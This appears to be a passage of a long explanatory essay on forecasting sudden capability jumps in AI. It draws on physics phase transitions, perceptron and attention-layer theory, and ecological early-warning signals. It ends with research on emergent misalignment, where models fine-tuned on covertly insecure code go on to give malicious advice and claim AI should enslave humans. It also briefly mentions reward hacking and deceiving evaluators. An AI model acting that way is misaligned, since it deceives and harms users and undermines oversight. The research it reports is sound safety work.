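Lars Onsager published the full solution in 1944, in *Crystal Statistics. I. A Two-Dimensional Model with an Order-Disorder Transition*. It also covers magnets whose horizontal and vertical bonds have different strengths, J and J′. Anyone who knows the two strengths can calculate the threshold without an experiment, using the condition sinh(2J/Tc) × sinh(2J′/Tc) = 1. Halving the strength of the vertical bonds lowers Tc to about 1.64J, and cutting it to a tenth lowers Tc to 0.91J.

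### How many patterns a perceptron can store

A perceptron is a single artificial neuron. It multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive or −1 if it is negative. Suppose someone draws P input patterns, tosses a coin to label each one +1 or −1, and asks whether any choice of weights gets all the labels right.

Thomas Cover answered this in 1965 by counting. Unless the patterns happen to line up in some special way, the share of possible labellings that a perceptron can reproduce equals the chance of getting fewer than N heads in P − 1 coin tosses. With two patterns per weight, that chance is exactly one half. On either side, it depends on the number of weights:

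| Number of weights | 1.8 patterns per weight | 2 patterns per weight | 2.2 patterns per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 50% | 33% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 99.9999% | 50% | 0.001% |

When the control parameter is the number of patterns per weight, the width of the change shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of weights, so the change becomes a step in the limit of infinite N. It therefore meets the third test, sharpening with system size.

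Elizabeth Gardner reached the same capacity in 1988 with methods from the physics of disordered magnets. She calculated the volume of weight settings that store all the patterns and found that it shrinks to zero at two patterns per weight. Her approach also works for problems that Cover's counting can't handle. For example, if each weight can only be +1 or −1, later calculations put the capacity at about 0.83 patterns per weight.

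### Learning a rule from examples

A perceptron that stores random labels learns nothing it can apply to new patterns, so physicists also study a problem in which a second perceptron with hidden weights, the "teacher", supplies the labels. The "student" has to recover the teacher's rule from examples. In the best-known version, all the weights are +1 or −1, and the order parameter is the overlap R between the two sets of weights, which is 1 when identical and about 0 when unrelated. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* explains that the student's error on new inputs depends only on R. The two perceptrons disagree on a fraction arccos(R)/π of random inputs.

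A rough count shows why learning ends in a jump. A student with one wrong weight in 1,000 has an overlap of 0.998 with the teacher and disagrees with it on 2 per cent of inputs. It would get about 25 of 1,245 examples wrong, so the data almost certainly rule it out. Students with more wrong weights make more mistakes, but there are vastly more of them, and some may fit all the examples by luck. The number of students with overlap R is about e^(N S(R)), where S(R) is an entropy, and the fraction of them that fit all αN examples is (1 − arccos(R)/π)^(αN). For every overlap below 1, the expected number of students that fit all the examples goes to zero once α exceeds about 1.448. The last to disappear as α increases have an overlap of about 0.7 and still disagree with the teacher on a quarter of new inputs, so the error drops from a large value straight to zero.

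Averaging the number of weight settings that fit the data puts the threshold too high, because a few unusual datasets with huge numbers of such settings inflate the average. The full calculation gives about 1.245 examples per weight, or 1,245 examples for 1,000 weights, according to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025). Below the threshold, exponentially many weight settings fit the data, while above it only the teacher's does. No method could identify the weights from fewer than 1,000 examples, since identifying 1,000 binary weights takes 1,000 bits and each label supplies at most one.

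Physicists first derived the threshold with the replica method, which was not mathematically rigorous. In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved that the result, about 1.249 examples per weight, was correct. They also found that the transition depends on which weights are allowed. When some of the teacher's weights are zero and the rest follow a bell curve, the error falls smoothly, with no transition. With three classes instead of two, there is still a jump, but it comes at about 2.45 examples per input, according to *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (2022). That problem has twice as many weights, so this is about 1.2 examples per weight.

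### Enough data, but no way to learn

An algorithm may be unable to find a rule even when there is enough data to identify it. Checking every setting of 1,000 binary weights would take about 10³⁰¹ trials. Barbier and colleagues compared the theoretical threshold with the performance of generalised approximate message passing, an efficient algorithm that repeatedly refines its estimate of each weight. This algorithm learns the perceptron's rule perfectly only above about 1.493 examples per weight. For 1,000 weights, between about 1,249 and 1,493 examples are enough to determine every weight, but the algorithm does not recover them all.

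The gap corresponds to a metastable state. From 1.249, perfect learning has the lowest free energy, but the algorithm remains in a local minimum with higher free energy, much as pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point. That minimum disappears at 1.493, the spinodal point. Physicists had calculated this number decades earlier without connecting it to algorithms. Barbier and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that did better in the gap and suspected that none exists, but left the question open.

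Other learning problems have similar gaps:

| Rule to be learned | Examples per input that determine the rule | Examples per input at which the algorithm finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron with weights of ±1 | 1.249 | 1.493 |
| "Symmetric door" | 1 | 1.566 |
| Network with two hidden units | 1.54 | 1.99 |

The symmetric door is a perceptron whose output depends on whether the weighted sum is far from zero in either direction. Barbier and colleagues also trained an ordinary neural network with two hidden layers on this problem. It learned the rule only approximately and needed considerably more data than the specialised algorithm. The figures for two hidden units with weights of ±1 come from *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021).

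A forecast based on the amount of data that determines a rule could therefore be much too early, while one based on the best current algorithm could be too late. With 1,300 examples, the algorithm above would produce a perceptron that still makes many mistakes. A better algorithm that needed only enough data to determine the rule would produce a perfect perceptron from the same examples, so performance would jump without any change in the control parameter. The capability overhang that Krakovna's group described is a similar possibility.

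### How long a network takes to learn

The perceptron thresholds are amounts of data, whereas *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) calculates learning times. It studies deep linear networks, which have several layers but only multiply and add. A single layer could compute anything these networks can, but their learning is still nonlinear because they multiply their layers' weights together.

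The theory splits the relation between inputs and correct outputs into independent patterns of correlation, each with a strength s. If u is how much of one pattern the network has learned, then

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is a constant that depends on the size of the training steps. When u is small, it grows in proportion to itself, so learning starts extremely slowly. Growth then accelerates, and it levels off as u approaches s. Starting from u = 0.000001, the times in units of τ are:

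| Strength of the pattern | 10% learned | 50% learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

A pattern that is half as strong takes nearly twice as long to learn. If the starting weights made the initial u a thousand times smaller, the weakest pattern in the table would be half learned at time 10.4 instead of 6.9, but the climb from 10 to 90 per cent would still take 2.2. The change looks more abrupt because the wait before it is longer. The curve stays smooth however many neurons the network has, so the change is not a phase transition in training time. It can also be predicted from early measurements, because the logarithm of u at first rises in a straight line, which someone who knew which pattern to measure could extrapolate.

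Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 inputs, each with 1,000 features generated by an artificial family tree. Their curves matched both linear and nonlinear networks reasonably well, though they warned that the match with nonlinear networks probably depended on the task. The review *Neural networks* (2023) describes how the same theory reproduces the way children learn broad distinctions between kinds of things before finer ones. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) uses modules built from linear networks to study more realistic nonlinear networks.

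### Thresholds in attention layers

Language models rely on attention, and physicists have recently solved some very simple versions of it. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) studies a single attention layer given sentences of two random tokens. The correct output combines the tokens based partly on their content and partly on their position. The layer can imitate this by using either position or content, and the order parameters measure how closely its weights have aligned with each.

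The solution with the lowest training loss uses the position of tokens when there is little data, and switches to their content once the number of examples per dimension of the token vectors passes a calculated threshold. The threshold rises as position becomes more important to the task. Simulations with 1,000-dimensional vectors agreed well with the theory, and the agreement improved as the vectors got longer.

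To get this agreement, Cui and colleagues had to start training close to the solution they wanted. For the solution that uses content, this meant starting from the correct weights, which nobody would have in practice. From random starting weights, training could end in either solution or get stuck in another. The calculated threshold therefore determines which solution is best for a given amount of data, but training may settle on a different one.

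A calculation from June 2026 is closer to a circuit in real language models. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studies the copy head, which does the same job as the first head in the two-head induction circuit. The model has one layer and one head, and must output the previous token at each position in a random sequence. With few training sequences, the head attends equally to all positions. In the paper's main example, copying becomes the better solution at about 300 training sequences. For long sequences of L tokens, this threshold grows roughly as L(ln L)², so doubling the length from 25 to 50 would about triple the number of training sequences needed.

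Networks trained in the ordinary way jumped where the formula predicted, and all of them reached the better solution. The transition is first-order. Without softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights adding up to one, the network instead went through a continuous transition to attending equally to every token, then gradually shifted towards copying.

Lavie and colleagues conclude that the first-order transition gives no advance signal and is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities", yet they also calculated where it would occur. These results are compatible because they assume different information. A developer who only tracked the head's behaviour as the dataset grew would see no sign of the jump beforehand, but a theorist who knew the task, the sequence length, the number of possible tokens and the training settings could calculate the threshold before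 training any network.

Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, calculated when several softmax heads in one layer begin to respond to different features of the data. In their model, the heads learn strong features first and weaker ones as the amount of data grows. These transitions are continuous, so softmax does not always produce a jump without warning. The type of transition evidently depends on the task as well as the attention function.

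Catteau and colleagues also trained small versions of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on datasets of different sizes. Attention heads that track grammatical relations appeared sharply over a certain range of dataset sizes, and results varied more between runs near the change. The researchers consider this strong evidence for a phase transition but acknowledge that finite experiments alone cannot establish one. They used one model size and left comparisons between sizes to future work. The solvable model reproduces the general shape of the BERT curves, but nobody used it to calculate the threshold for BERT.

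### Shared exponents and measured temperatures

A forecaster might hope to avoid such detailed calculations by relying on universality. Near a continuous transition, quantities such as the susceptibility follow power laws, and physicists believe, without a general proof, that the exponents depend only on a few broad features of the system, including its dimension and the range of its interactions. Lecture notes from MIT derive one example for the flat magnet. Its heat capacity grows logarithmically as the temperature approaches Tc, whether the vertical bonds are as strong as the horizontal ones or a tenth as strong.

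Universality does not extend to the critical point, which in that example moves from 2.27J to 0.91J. Similarly, water and ethane have the same critical exponents, but ethane's critical point is at 32 °C, more than 300 degrees below water's. A forecaster who correctly identified the type of transition would know how a system behaves close to the threshold, but would still have to find the threshold some other way.

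Universality also appears in machine learning. Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of energy-based models*, studied restricted Boltzmann machines, networks that learn to generate data like their training examples. They found a series of transitions during training and showed, using data of increasing dimension, that these were phase transitions in the physicist's sense. The first has the same exponents as the mean-field magnet, but no one could have predicted from the exponents alone how long training would take to reach the transition.

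For most materials, people measure the transition temperature. Iron loses its magnetism at about 770 °C, and engineers can look this up because every sample of pure iron behaves the same way. Developers of a new AI model have no earlier sample of it to test. They can measure smaller models, but then they need a reliable way to extrapolate to the new model's size.

### Phase diagrams that no algorithm can compute

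Bausch, Cubitt and Watson (2019), in *Uncomputability of Phase Diagrams*, proved that no general algorithm can determine a material's phases, even from a full description of its interactions. They constructed a two-dimensional lattice of quantum spins in which every site follows the same rules, with one adjustable number as the control parameter. The lattice's lowest-energy state encodes the steps of a computer program, and the control parameter supplies the program's input.

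The lattice is in one phase if the program eventually stops and in another if it runs forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. A procedure that could always identify the lattice's phase would solve Turing's problem, so there can't be one. The undecidable cases fill a range of values of the control parameter, so a forecaster could not dismiss them as isolated points.

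The proof also limits what anyone can learn from small samples. A computer can in principle calculate the state of any finite lattice, but the phases belong to an infinite one. If a rule always gave a size large enough to reveal the infinite lattice's phase, a computer could calculate the state at that size and again solve Turing's problem. So no such rule can exist for all lattices of this kind.

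Bausch and colleagues designed their lattice to have this property, and their theorem doesn't prevent anyone from solving particular systems, as Onsager did. There is also no evidence that the thresholds of neural networks are uncomputable. The theorem rules out only the claim that the critical point of a genuine transition can always be calculated. For AI systems, the lack of basic inputs for such a calculation is a much more immediate problem.

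### What a forecaster would need

Each of the successful calculations for learning systems started from the same four kinds of information:

| Calculation | Data | Architecture | Order parameter or similar measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage capacity | Patterns with random labels | One neuron | Share of labellings it can store | Infinitely many weights |
| Learning from a teacher | Random inputs with the teacher's labels | One neuron with weights of ±1 | Overlap with the teacher | Infinitely many weights and examples, at a fixed ratio |
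| Deep linear networks | Uncorrelated inputs with known links to the outputs | Linear layers | Strength of each learned pattern | Very small training steps and starting weights |
| Position or content | Random two-token sentences | One attention layer | Alignment with position and with content | Infinitely long token vectors, with examples in proportion |
| Copy head | Random token sequences | One attention head | Strength of the copying pattern | Infinite model width and long sequences |

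The largest gap between these learning problems and frontier models, the most capable systems at any given time, is in the data. *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Learning* (Bahri, Kadmon and colleagues, 2019) points out that for real tasks it may be impossible even to specify the data distribution mathematically. A company can store every document it trains a model on and still have no formula for the distribution of human writing. When a model also learns from the results of its own actions, the data change as the model changes.

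Developers know their own architectures, but nobody has reduced a frontier model, with its many layers and many heads per layer, to a few equations as Lavie and colleagues did for a single head. It is also unclear which large-size limit would apply. The perceptron theory keeps the ratio of examples to weights fixed as both grow, whereas developers of language models also change the number of layers, the length of the texts and the mixture of data.

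The order parameter may be the hardest input to supply for a dangerous ability. In the perceptron and attention models, it measures how close the learner is to a solution that the theorist already knows. But nobody can write down the weights of a model that can plan a cyberattack, for example. Researchers could use a test score instead, but a score can measure an ability without appearing in any equation they can solve.

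A developer who did have all these inputs could use the calculated critical point to anticipate a jump that monitoring would miss, and could schedule tests around it or limit the relevant training data to stay below it. The builders of the first nuclear reactor likewise approached its critical point in steps. The developer would need a safety margin large enough to cover errors in the theory. For the perceptron, the rough count predicted a threshold of 1,448 examples, but the true threshold was about 1,245, so a developer who relied on the prediction might have passed the real threshold without realising.

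The calculation would also have to account for the training algorithm, which may need more data than is theoretically necessary to learn the ability, and improving the algorithm may suddenly close that gap. Even then, the calculation would not show whether the ability is harmful. The perceptron with 1,245 examples meets the first four of the five tests about as well as any learning system could, but it has only learned to sort random patterns into two groups. Empirical forecasts such as those of Snell and colleagues need far fewer inputs, but so far they have been reliable only a short distance beyond the models researchers have already measured.

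## Warning signals before a transition

No one knows enough about a frontier model to calculate a critical point for it. Ecologists and climate scientists, who also rarely have exact equations for their systems, have tried to detect an approaching threshold from how the system fluctuates. If this worked for neural networks, a developer could get a warning without knowing where the threshold was, and a genuine phase transition might then be safer than other kinds of sudden change.

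### Why a system slows down

Picture a ball at the bottom of a valley filled with thick oil. The curvature k describes how steeply the sides rise. If something pushes the ball a distance x from the bottom, it rolls back at a speed of kx, so the disturbance shrinks as

x(t) = x(0) e^(−kt)

After a time of 1/k, about 37 per cent of it is left. Now suppose that small random kicks keep disturbing the ball. In a steep valley the ball recovers from each kick before many others arrive, while in a shallow one their effects pile up. The variance of its position is

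variance = D/k

where D measures the strength of the kicks. Halving k therefore doubles both the recovery time and the variance. At a continuous transition k falls to zero, and both grow without limit. This is critical slowing down. A third sign is that successive measurements become more alike, because the ball has moved less in between. With D = 1 and measurements one unit of time apart, the numbers are:

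| Curvature k | Recovery time | Variance | Correlation between successive measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 20 | 0.95 |

All three signs come from the same k, so seeing all three is not much more convincing than seeing one. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) makes this point about early-warning statistics in general. The variance can also rise because the kicks get stronger while the valley stays the same.

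For the magnet above its critical temperature Tc, the curvature at zero magnetisation is T − Tc. The variance therefore grows as 1/(T − Tc), as does the response to a weak outside field, so an observer can learn as much from the fluctuations as from applying the field, including where the threshold is. In suitable units, one divided by the variance is 0.10 at 1.10 Tc and 0.06 at 1.06 Tc, and a straight line through these points reaches zero at Tc.

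Fluctuations can warn of a transition only if the temperature changes slowly. If a system needs 20 units of time to recover from a disturbance but reaches the threshold in five, its fluctuations cannot grow to their full size first.

### Transitions that give no signal

At a first-order transition, the valley that holds the system need not flatten. For example, when the external field on a downward-magnetised magnet at 0.9 Tc passes zero, the upward state becomes the favoured one, but the valley that holds the magnet still has a curvature of about 0.24 Tc, the same as for an unmagnetised magnet at 1.24 Tc. An observer could not tell from the magnet's small fluctuations that a better state now exists.

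The curvature k does fall to zero later, at the spinodal point, where the old valley disappears. A system that stays in the old state until then will slow down, but the warning comes late. Near that point, k is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance, so the variance doubles only after the system has covered three quarters of the distance.

Noise may push the system out of its valley before that. Near the spinodal point, the height of the hill between the two valleys is proportional to k³, so when the variance has doubled, the hill is an eighth of its original height. If the hill was originally 24 times the strength of the noise, it is now three times, and the average wait for a chance crossing has fallen by a factor of several hundred million. A noisy system will probably leave the valley before anyone can be confident that its variance is rising.

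A system can also change abruptly when a sudden shock pushes it out of a stable state, or when conditions change too fast for it to adjust. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) groups both cases with noise-driven jumps, as abrupt changes that theory does not associate with critical slowing down.

Even when a system slows down before a transition, the variable being measured may not show it. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, used fairly simple ecological models to show that the usual signals can be absent before a collapse. A system with several variables can be disturbed in several directions, and it may recover more slowly in only one of them. If the measured variable hardly moves in that direction, its variance hardly changes. They conclude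 that predicting a collapse requires detailed knowledge of the approaching transition, which researchers often get only after the transition has happened.

### Lakes, climate and beehives

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) made the idea prominent. The paper called critical points in ecosystems, financial markets and the climate extremely difficult to predict, but suggested that generic signals might reveal an approaching threshold in a wide class of systems. In a passage quoted in *Just Before Collapse* (Kloor, 2009), Scheffer and colleagues recommend using the signals where there is already reason to suspect a critical transition.

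Some early evidence was encouraging. Lenton (2011) reported that researchers had found slowing down before abrupt changes in climate models and in records of the ancient climate. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored an unaltered lake nearby. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. This is stronger evidence than a historical record because the researchers caused the change and could compare the two lakes, though they also knew that a change was likely.

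Most studies look for signals that came before a known collapse, which can make an unreliable signal look reliable. Suppose five lakes in a hundred are about to collapse, and a signal appears in 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. It will appear in four of the five and in 19 of the other 95, so about one in six lakes with the signal is about to collapse. Someone who studied only the lakes that collapsed would see the signal in 80 per cent of them and miss the 19 false alarms.

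In 2012, Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings compared this mistake to the prosecutor's fallacy, in which a court mistakes the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent for the probability that the defendant is innocent. They simulated systems that collapsed purely by chance, with no threshold approaching, and found that common warning statistics still rose too often. Choosing systems because they collapsed also selects for the warning signal, since a system that crosses the hill by chance has usually had a run of kicks in one direction, which makes its record just before the crossing look slow and variable.

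False alarms can have other causes. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identified classes of systems that always show the signals although they have no critical transition. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* points out that simulation studies evaluate the signals after the fact, whereas a manager doesn't know whether a bird population is about to crash.

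Proverbio and colleagues tested the method on ten beehives in northern Italy. Mites infested five colonies, which eventually collapsed, while treatment kept the other five nearly free of mites. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes. The researchers calculated the statistics as a beekeeper would have had to, using only the data available up to each date, and asked how well each one separated the two groups. The score they used is the chance that a randomly chosen collapsing hive gives a stronger signal than a randomly chosen survivor, so a coin toss would get 0.5:

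| Signal | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising correlation between successive readings | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and correlation often rose in the collapsing hives, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy ones. A simple fall in temperature was a better warning sign than either, but when the researchers applied the best temperature threshold to the 20-minute readings, the alarm went off in all ten hives, including the healthy ones. Ten colonies are too few to score the signals precisely, and hive temperature is an imperfect guide to a colony's strength.

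Better data might not have helped. In a mathematical model of a colony that does slow down before it collapses, the signals became statistically reliable only after about 1,600 days of frequent measurements. One-year records showed no lasting signal, and mites can destroy a colony in one or two years. O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about lakes in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*.

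Some of these problems do not arise with neural networks. Developers can measure a model as often as they like. They can also train small models many times, including runs in which the transition never happens, so they can count false alarms, which is very hard to do with lakes.

### Watching losses move together

Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer proposed a warning signal for neural networks in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2026). They reason that acquiring a new ability, unlike memorising a single example, affects many examples at once. When this starts, the network's losses on those examples should begin to rise and fall together, perhaps before the average loss improves noticeably.

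To calculate what Hennick and Corlouer call the spectral heat capacity, a researcher records a model's loss on a set of probe examples at regular intervals during training. Using a sliding window of the most recent recordings, the researcher calculates the covariance for every pair of examples, which measures how closely their losses move together. These covariances form a matrix whose eigenvalues give the strength of each independent pattern of joint movement. The spectral heat capacity is the variance of these eigenvalues, named by analogy with a material's heat capacity, which is related to the variance of its energy.

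Suppose there are ten probe examples and each loss fluctuates with a variance of 1. The table gives the result for three degrees of correlation between them:

| Correlation between any two losses | Largest eigenvalue | Each of the other nine | Spectral heat capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 9 |

No individual loss fluctuates more in the last row than in the first, so checking the examples separately would show no difference. The calculation also takes little compute, since it only requires running the model on the probe examples. A companion measure, the participation ratio, estimates how many patterns are active at once, and in the table it falls from 10 to about 3 and then to 1.

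Hennick and Corlouer accept that a first-order transition need not show critical slowing down. They compare using their method in such cases to detecting the first tiny crystal in supercooled water. In their picture, training has to find a narrow valley in the loss landscape. Once the network has turned into it, losses begin to move together before the network has gone far enough for the new ability to work. This kind of warning shows developers that a change has begun, whereas critical slowing down would show them that a threshold is near.

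How much warning a method gives depends on how weak a pattern it can detect. In the deep linear networks that Saxe and colleagues solved, a pattern with a final strength of 1 that starts at 0.000001 is half learned at time 6.9. A method that can detect the pattern at a strength of 0.001 does so at time 3.5, about halfway to that point, while one that needs a strength of 0.1 detects it only at time 5.8.

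Hennick and Corlouer tried the method on deep linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads, and emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example starts to misbehave much more widely. They located each transition by other means and compared its position with the spike in spectral heat capacity. The signal worked in essentially all of these settings without tuning. But Howe (2026) says in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* that Hennick and Corlouer report no lead times, false-alarm rate or comparison with simpler indicators. Without these, a developer who saw a spike could not tell whether a change would follow or how soon.

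They also state two limitations. Training is not a thermodynamic process, and the free energy of physics is usually not defined between the states that a network passes through, so they use the language of first- and second-order transitions loosely. The method also cannot detect a change in behaviour that affects none of the probe examples. A small random sample of probes is enough for modular addition but would not be enough for a large language model. The collapses that Boerlijst and colleagues describe were silent for the same reason, because the measurements missed the direction in which the system was changing. To detect a tendency such as deceiving evaluators, a developer would have to guess beforehand which examples it would affect.

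One reader objected that a skill learned gradually might also make losses move together. For example, if the ten losses fluctuate independently with a variance of 1, but each also falls steadily by 6 over the window, the shared decline adds 3 to every variance and covariance. The largest eigenvalue becomes 31, and the spectral heat capacity rises from 0 to 81. Subtracting the trend first would remove this effect, but might also remove part of the signal. An alarm about gradual learning could still be useful to a developer, as long as nobody took it for evidence of a phase transition.

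### Forecasts made in advance

Barez and colleagues conclude in their November 2026 survey that nearly all evidence for early warnings from a model's internals is retrospective. This includes evidence from the progress measures for grokking, which researchers derived from the finished circuit, and from the local learning coefficient. Such evidence resembles evidence from lakes already known to have collapsed, except that researchers studying models can also design the signal after seeing what it should have predicted.

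In a prospective test, researchers would define the event they want to predict and fix the probe examples, window length and alarm threshold before training begins. Each alarm would include a range of dates for the event. The researchers would also include runs in which the ability cannot form, so that they could count false alarms. The alarms should predict the event better than an obvious alternative, such as watching the training loss.

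Howe ran a test of this kind on induction heads in small transformers. The signal was the formation of the previous-token head, the first of the two heads in the induction circuit. Howe trained 30 transformers that differed only in their random starting point. Aoyama and colleagues' formula would predict that all of them gain the ability to copy repeated patterns at the same step, but they gained it between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head formed a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, and the runs formed the head in almost exactly the same order as they gained the ability.

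A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it was detecting the change as it happened. A signal can correlate highly with an event without giving early warning, and Howe argues that researchers should always report the lead time too.

To test for false alarms, Howe trained ten models on text without repetition and five with a single layer, none of which could develop induction heads. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15. Howe then fixed the rule, which predicted that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, before applying it to new runs. The prediction was correct in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a new artificial language.

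The most informative results came from Howe's attempts to make the rule fail. In one artificial language, knowing the previous token was useful in itself, so models formed the previous-token head whether or not they could form induction heads. The rule gave false alarms in all ten runs where induction was impossible. Howe eliminated these by requiring copying to show an early improvement at the same time as the head formed, and the combined rule gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. But Howe could design the test and the fix only because researchers already understood the circuit.

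Halving the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability's appearance, so a forecast of a fixed number of steps would have failed. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm typically came after about 84 per cent of the time the ability took to appear, and a rule based on this proportion was right in all five runs of a further test. If the same proportion held for an ability that appeared on day 80 of a training run, the alarm would come around day 67, early enough for a company to pause and investigate. Howe cannot explain the figure and does not know whether it applies to other abilities.

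In experiments on grokking, Howe also tested a general signal that required no knowledge of the circuit. It seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it produced false alarms in a confirmation test and turned out to respond largely to changes Howe had made to the training method. The spectral heat capacity is a different statistic, so this failure doesn't refute Hennick and Corlouer, but their signal has yet to pass a similar test.

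Howe's final alarms produced no false positives in a total of 33 runs where the ability could not form, but with that few runs the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 9 per cent. A bigger obstacle is that companies usually train a frontier model once, so they have no versions with the ability blocked to compare it with. They would also need to know which internal structure comes before the ability. Howe found that the previous-token head appeared before copying in three families of public language models. In one of them, OLMo-2, the head was present after 1 billion tokens but copying was not. Copying had appeared by the next checkpoint Howe examined, at 21 billion. For most dangerous abilities, researchers know of no such precursor.

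### The five tests

The control parameter here is training steps, as in most claims about sudden learning, so the network has no time to settle. The continuous transitions that Catteau and colleagues calculated for attention heads would be a better place to look for critical slowing down, because their control parameter is the amount of data, which researchers can hold fixed while a network settles.

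A test of a warning statistic also needs a separate measure of the change that the statistic is supposed to predict, because the statistic is not an order parameter. Howe first defined the change as reaching half of a run's highest score, but switched to a fixed score after a single outlier late in one run spoiled this definition. Hennick and Corlouer relied on transitions that other researchers had already found and measured.

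None of the signals can show that a change sharpens with system size. Losses can move together during gradual learning, and a previous-token head can form before a slow improvement as well as a fast one. Howe's wider model was only 25 per cent wider than the original, too small a difference to reveal a trend.

Howe's forecasts meet the requirement that a prediction be made beforehand, though only for one ability in small models. They predict when a particular training run will change, but they are made after most of the wait for that change is over. A calculated critical point would be available before training started, but Howe's forecasts need no equations for the data or the architecture.

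Almost all of this evidence concerns harmless abilities. The exceptions are emergent misalignment, which Hennick and Corlouer included in their tests, and reward hacking. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 model that predicts reward hacking from measurements taken during training, such as how far a system has drifted from its earlier behaviour. It scores 0.82 on the scale used for the beehives, well above any of the bee signals. Hennick and Corlouer's example of a harmful change is a legal assistant that learns racial bias from old court judgments late in training while its benchmark scores stay good. The bias would harm defendants even if it had built up gradually.

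## Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Emergent misalignment can follow fine-tuning, which is brief extra training on a small dataset. If the dataset shows an assistant behaving badly in one narrow field, the model may start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. This is one of the few harmful changes on which anyone has tried an early-warning signal. Edward Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that the change happens in a phase transition. If they are right, the misbehaviour itself has a threshold, which nobody has shown for the harmless skills that most of this research concerns.

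### Training on insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident. For an earlier project, they had trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and tested whether it could describe what it had learned. They also asked whether it was aligned with human values, and it gave itself a low score. According to a comment by Betley, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment*, the team then decided to check whether the model was right.

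Betley and colleagues trained a model on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes gave malicious advice, praised Nazis or asserted that AI should enslave humans, but most of its answers were normal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, put the misaligned share at 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards for their interesting results, and at 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The second figure is the fairer estimate of how often the model misbehaves.

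Control experiments narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code stayed aligned, and models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class mostly did too. When the training data contained insecure code only after a certain trigger, the model misbehaved on other subjects only when the trigger was present. The broad misbehaviour seems to depend on the assistant deceiving the user in the training data, since insecure code alone has much less effect.

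The main comparison has held up. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeats it with four models, including GPT-4o and a much newer one with 397 billion parameters, and alignment fell in all four after training on insecure code. The result from the security-class control is less clear-cut than it first looked, because Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 trained on that dataset gives misaligned answers if the question contains cues from the training prompts.

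### Emergent in another sense

Betley and colleagues use "emergent" for an unexpected generalisation, in which a model learns something much broader than its training examples, whereas Wei and colleagues use it for abilities that appear with scale. The evidence on whether scale matters to this generalisation is mixed.

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, each with two random seeds. Only two models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds, and across all the models the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found no clear relation with size when they trained eight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 harmful datasets. The worst affected model had 14 billion parameters, while one with 27 billion hardly changed, perhaps because its unusual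 design left much of the network out of reach of the fine-tuning method.

The choice of dataset may explain the disagreement. Owain Evans, who worked on the original study, suggests in an 80,000 Hours interview (*Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*) that a weak model may not understand why it is bad to give a user code with an undisclosed security hole. Other narrow datasets do affect weaker models. On this account, understanding the code depends on scale, and the misbehaviour follows from that understanding.

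### A direction that turns

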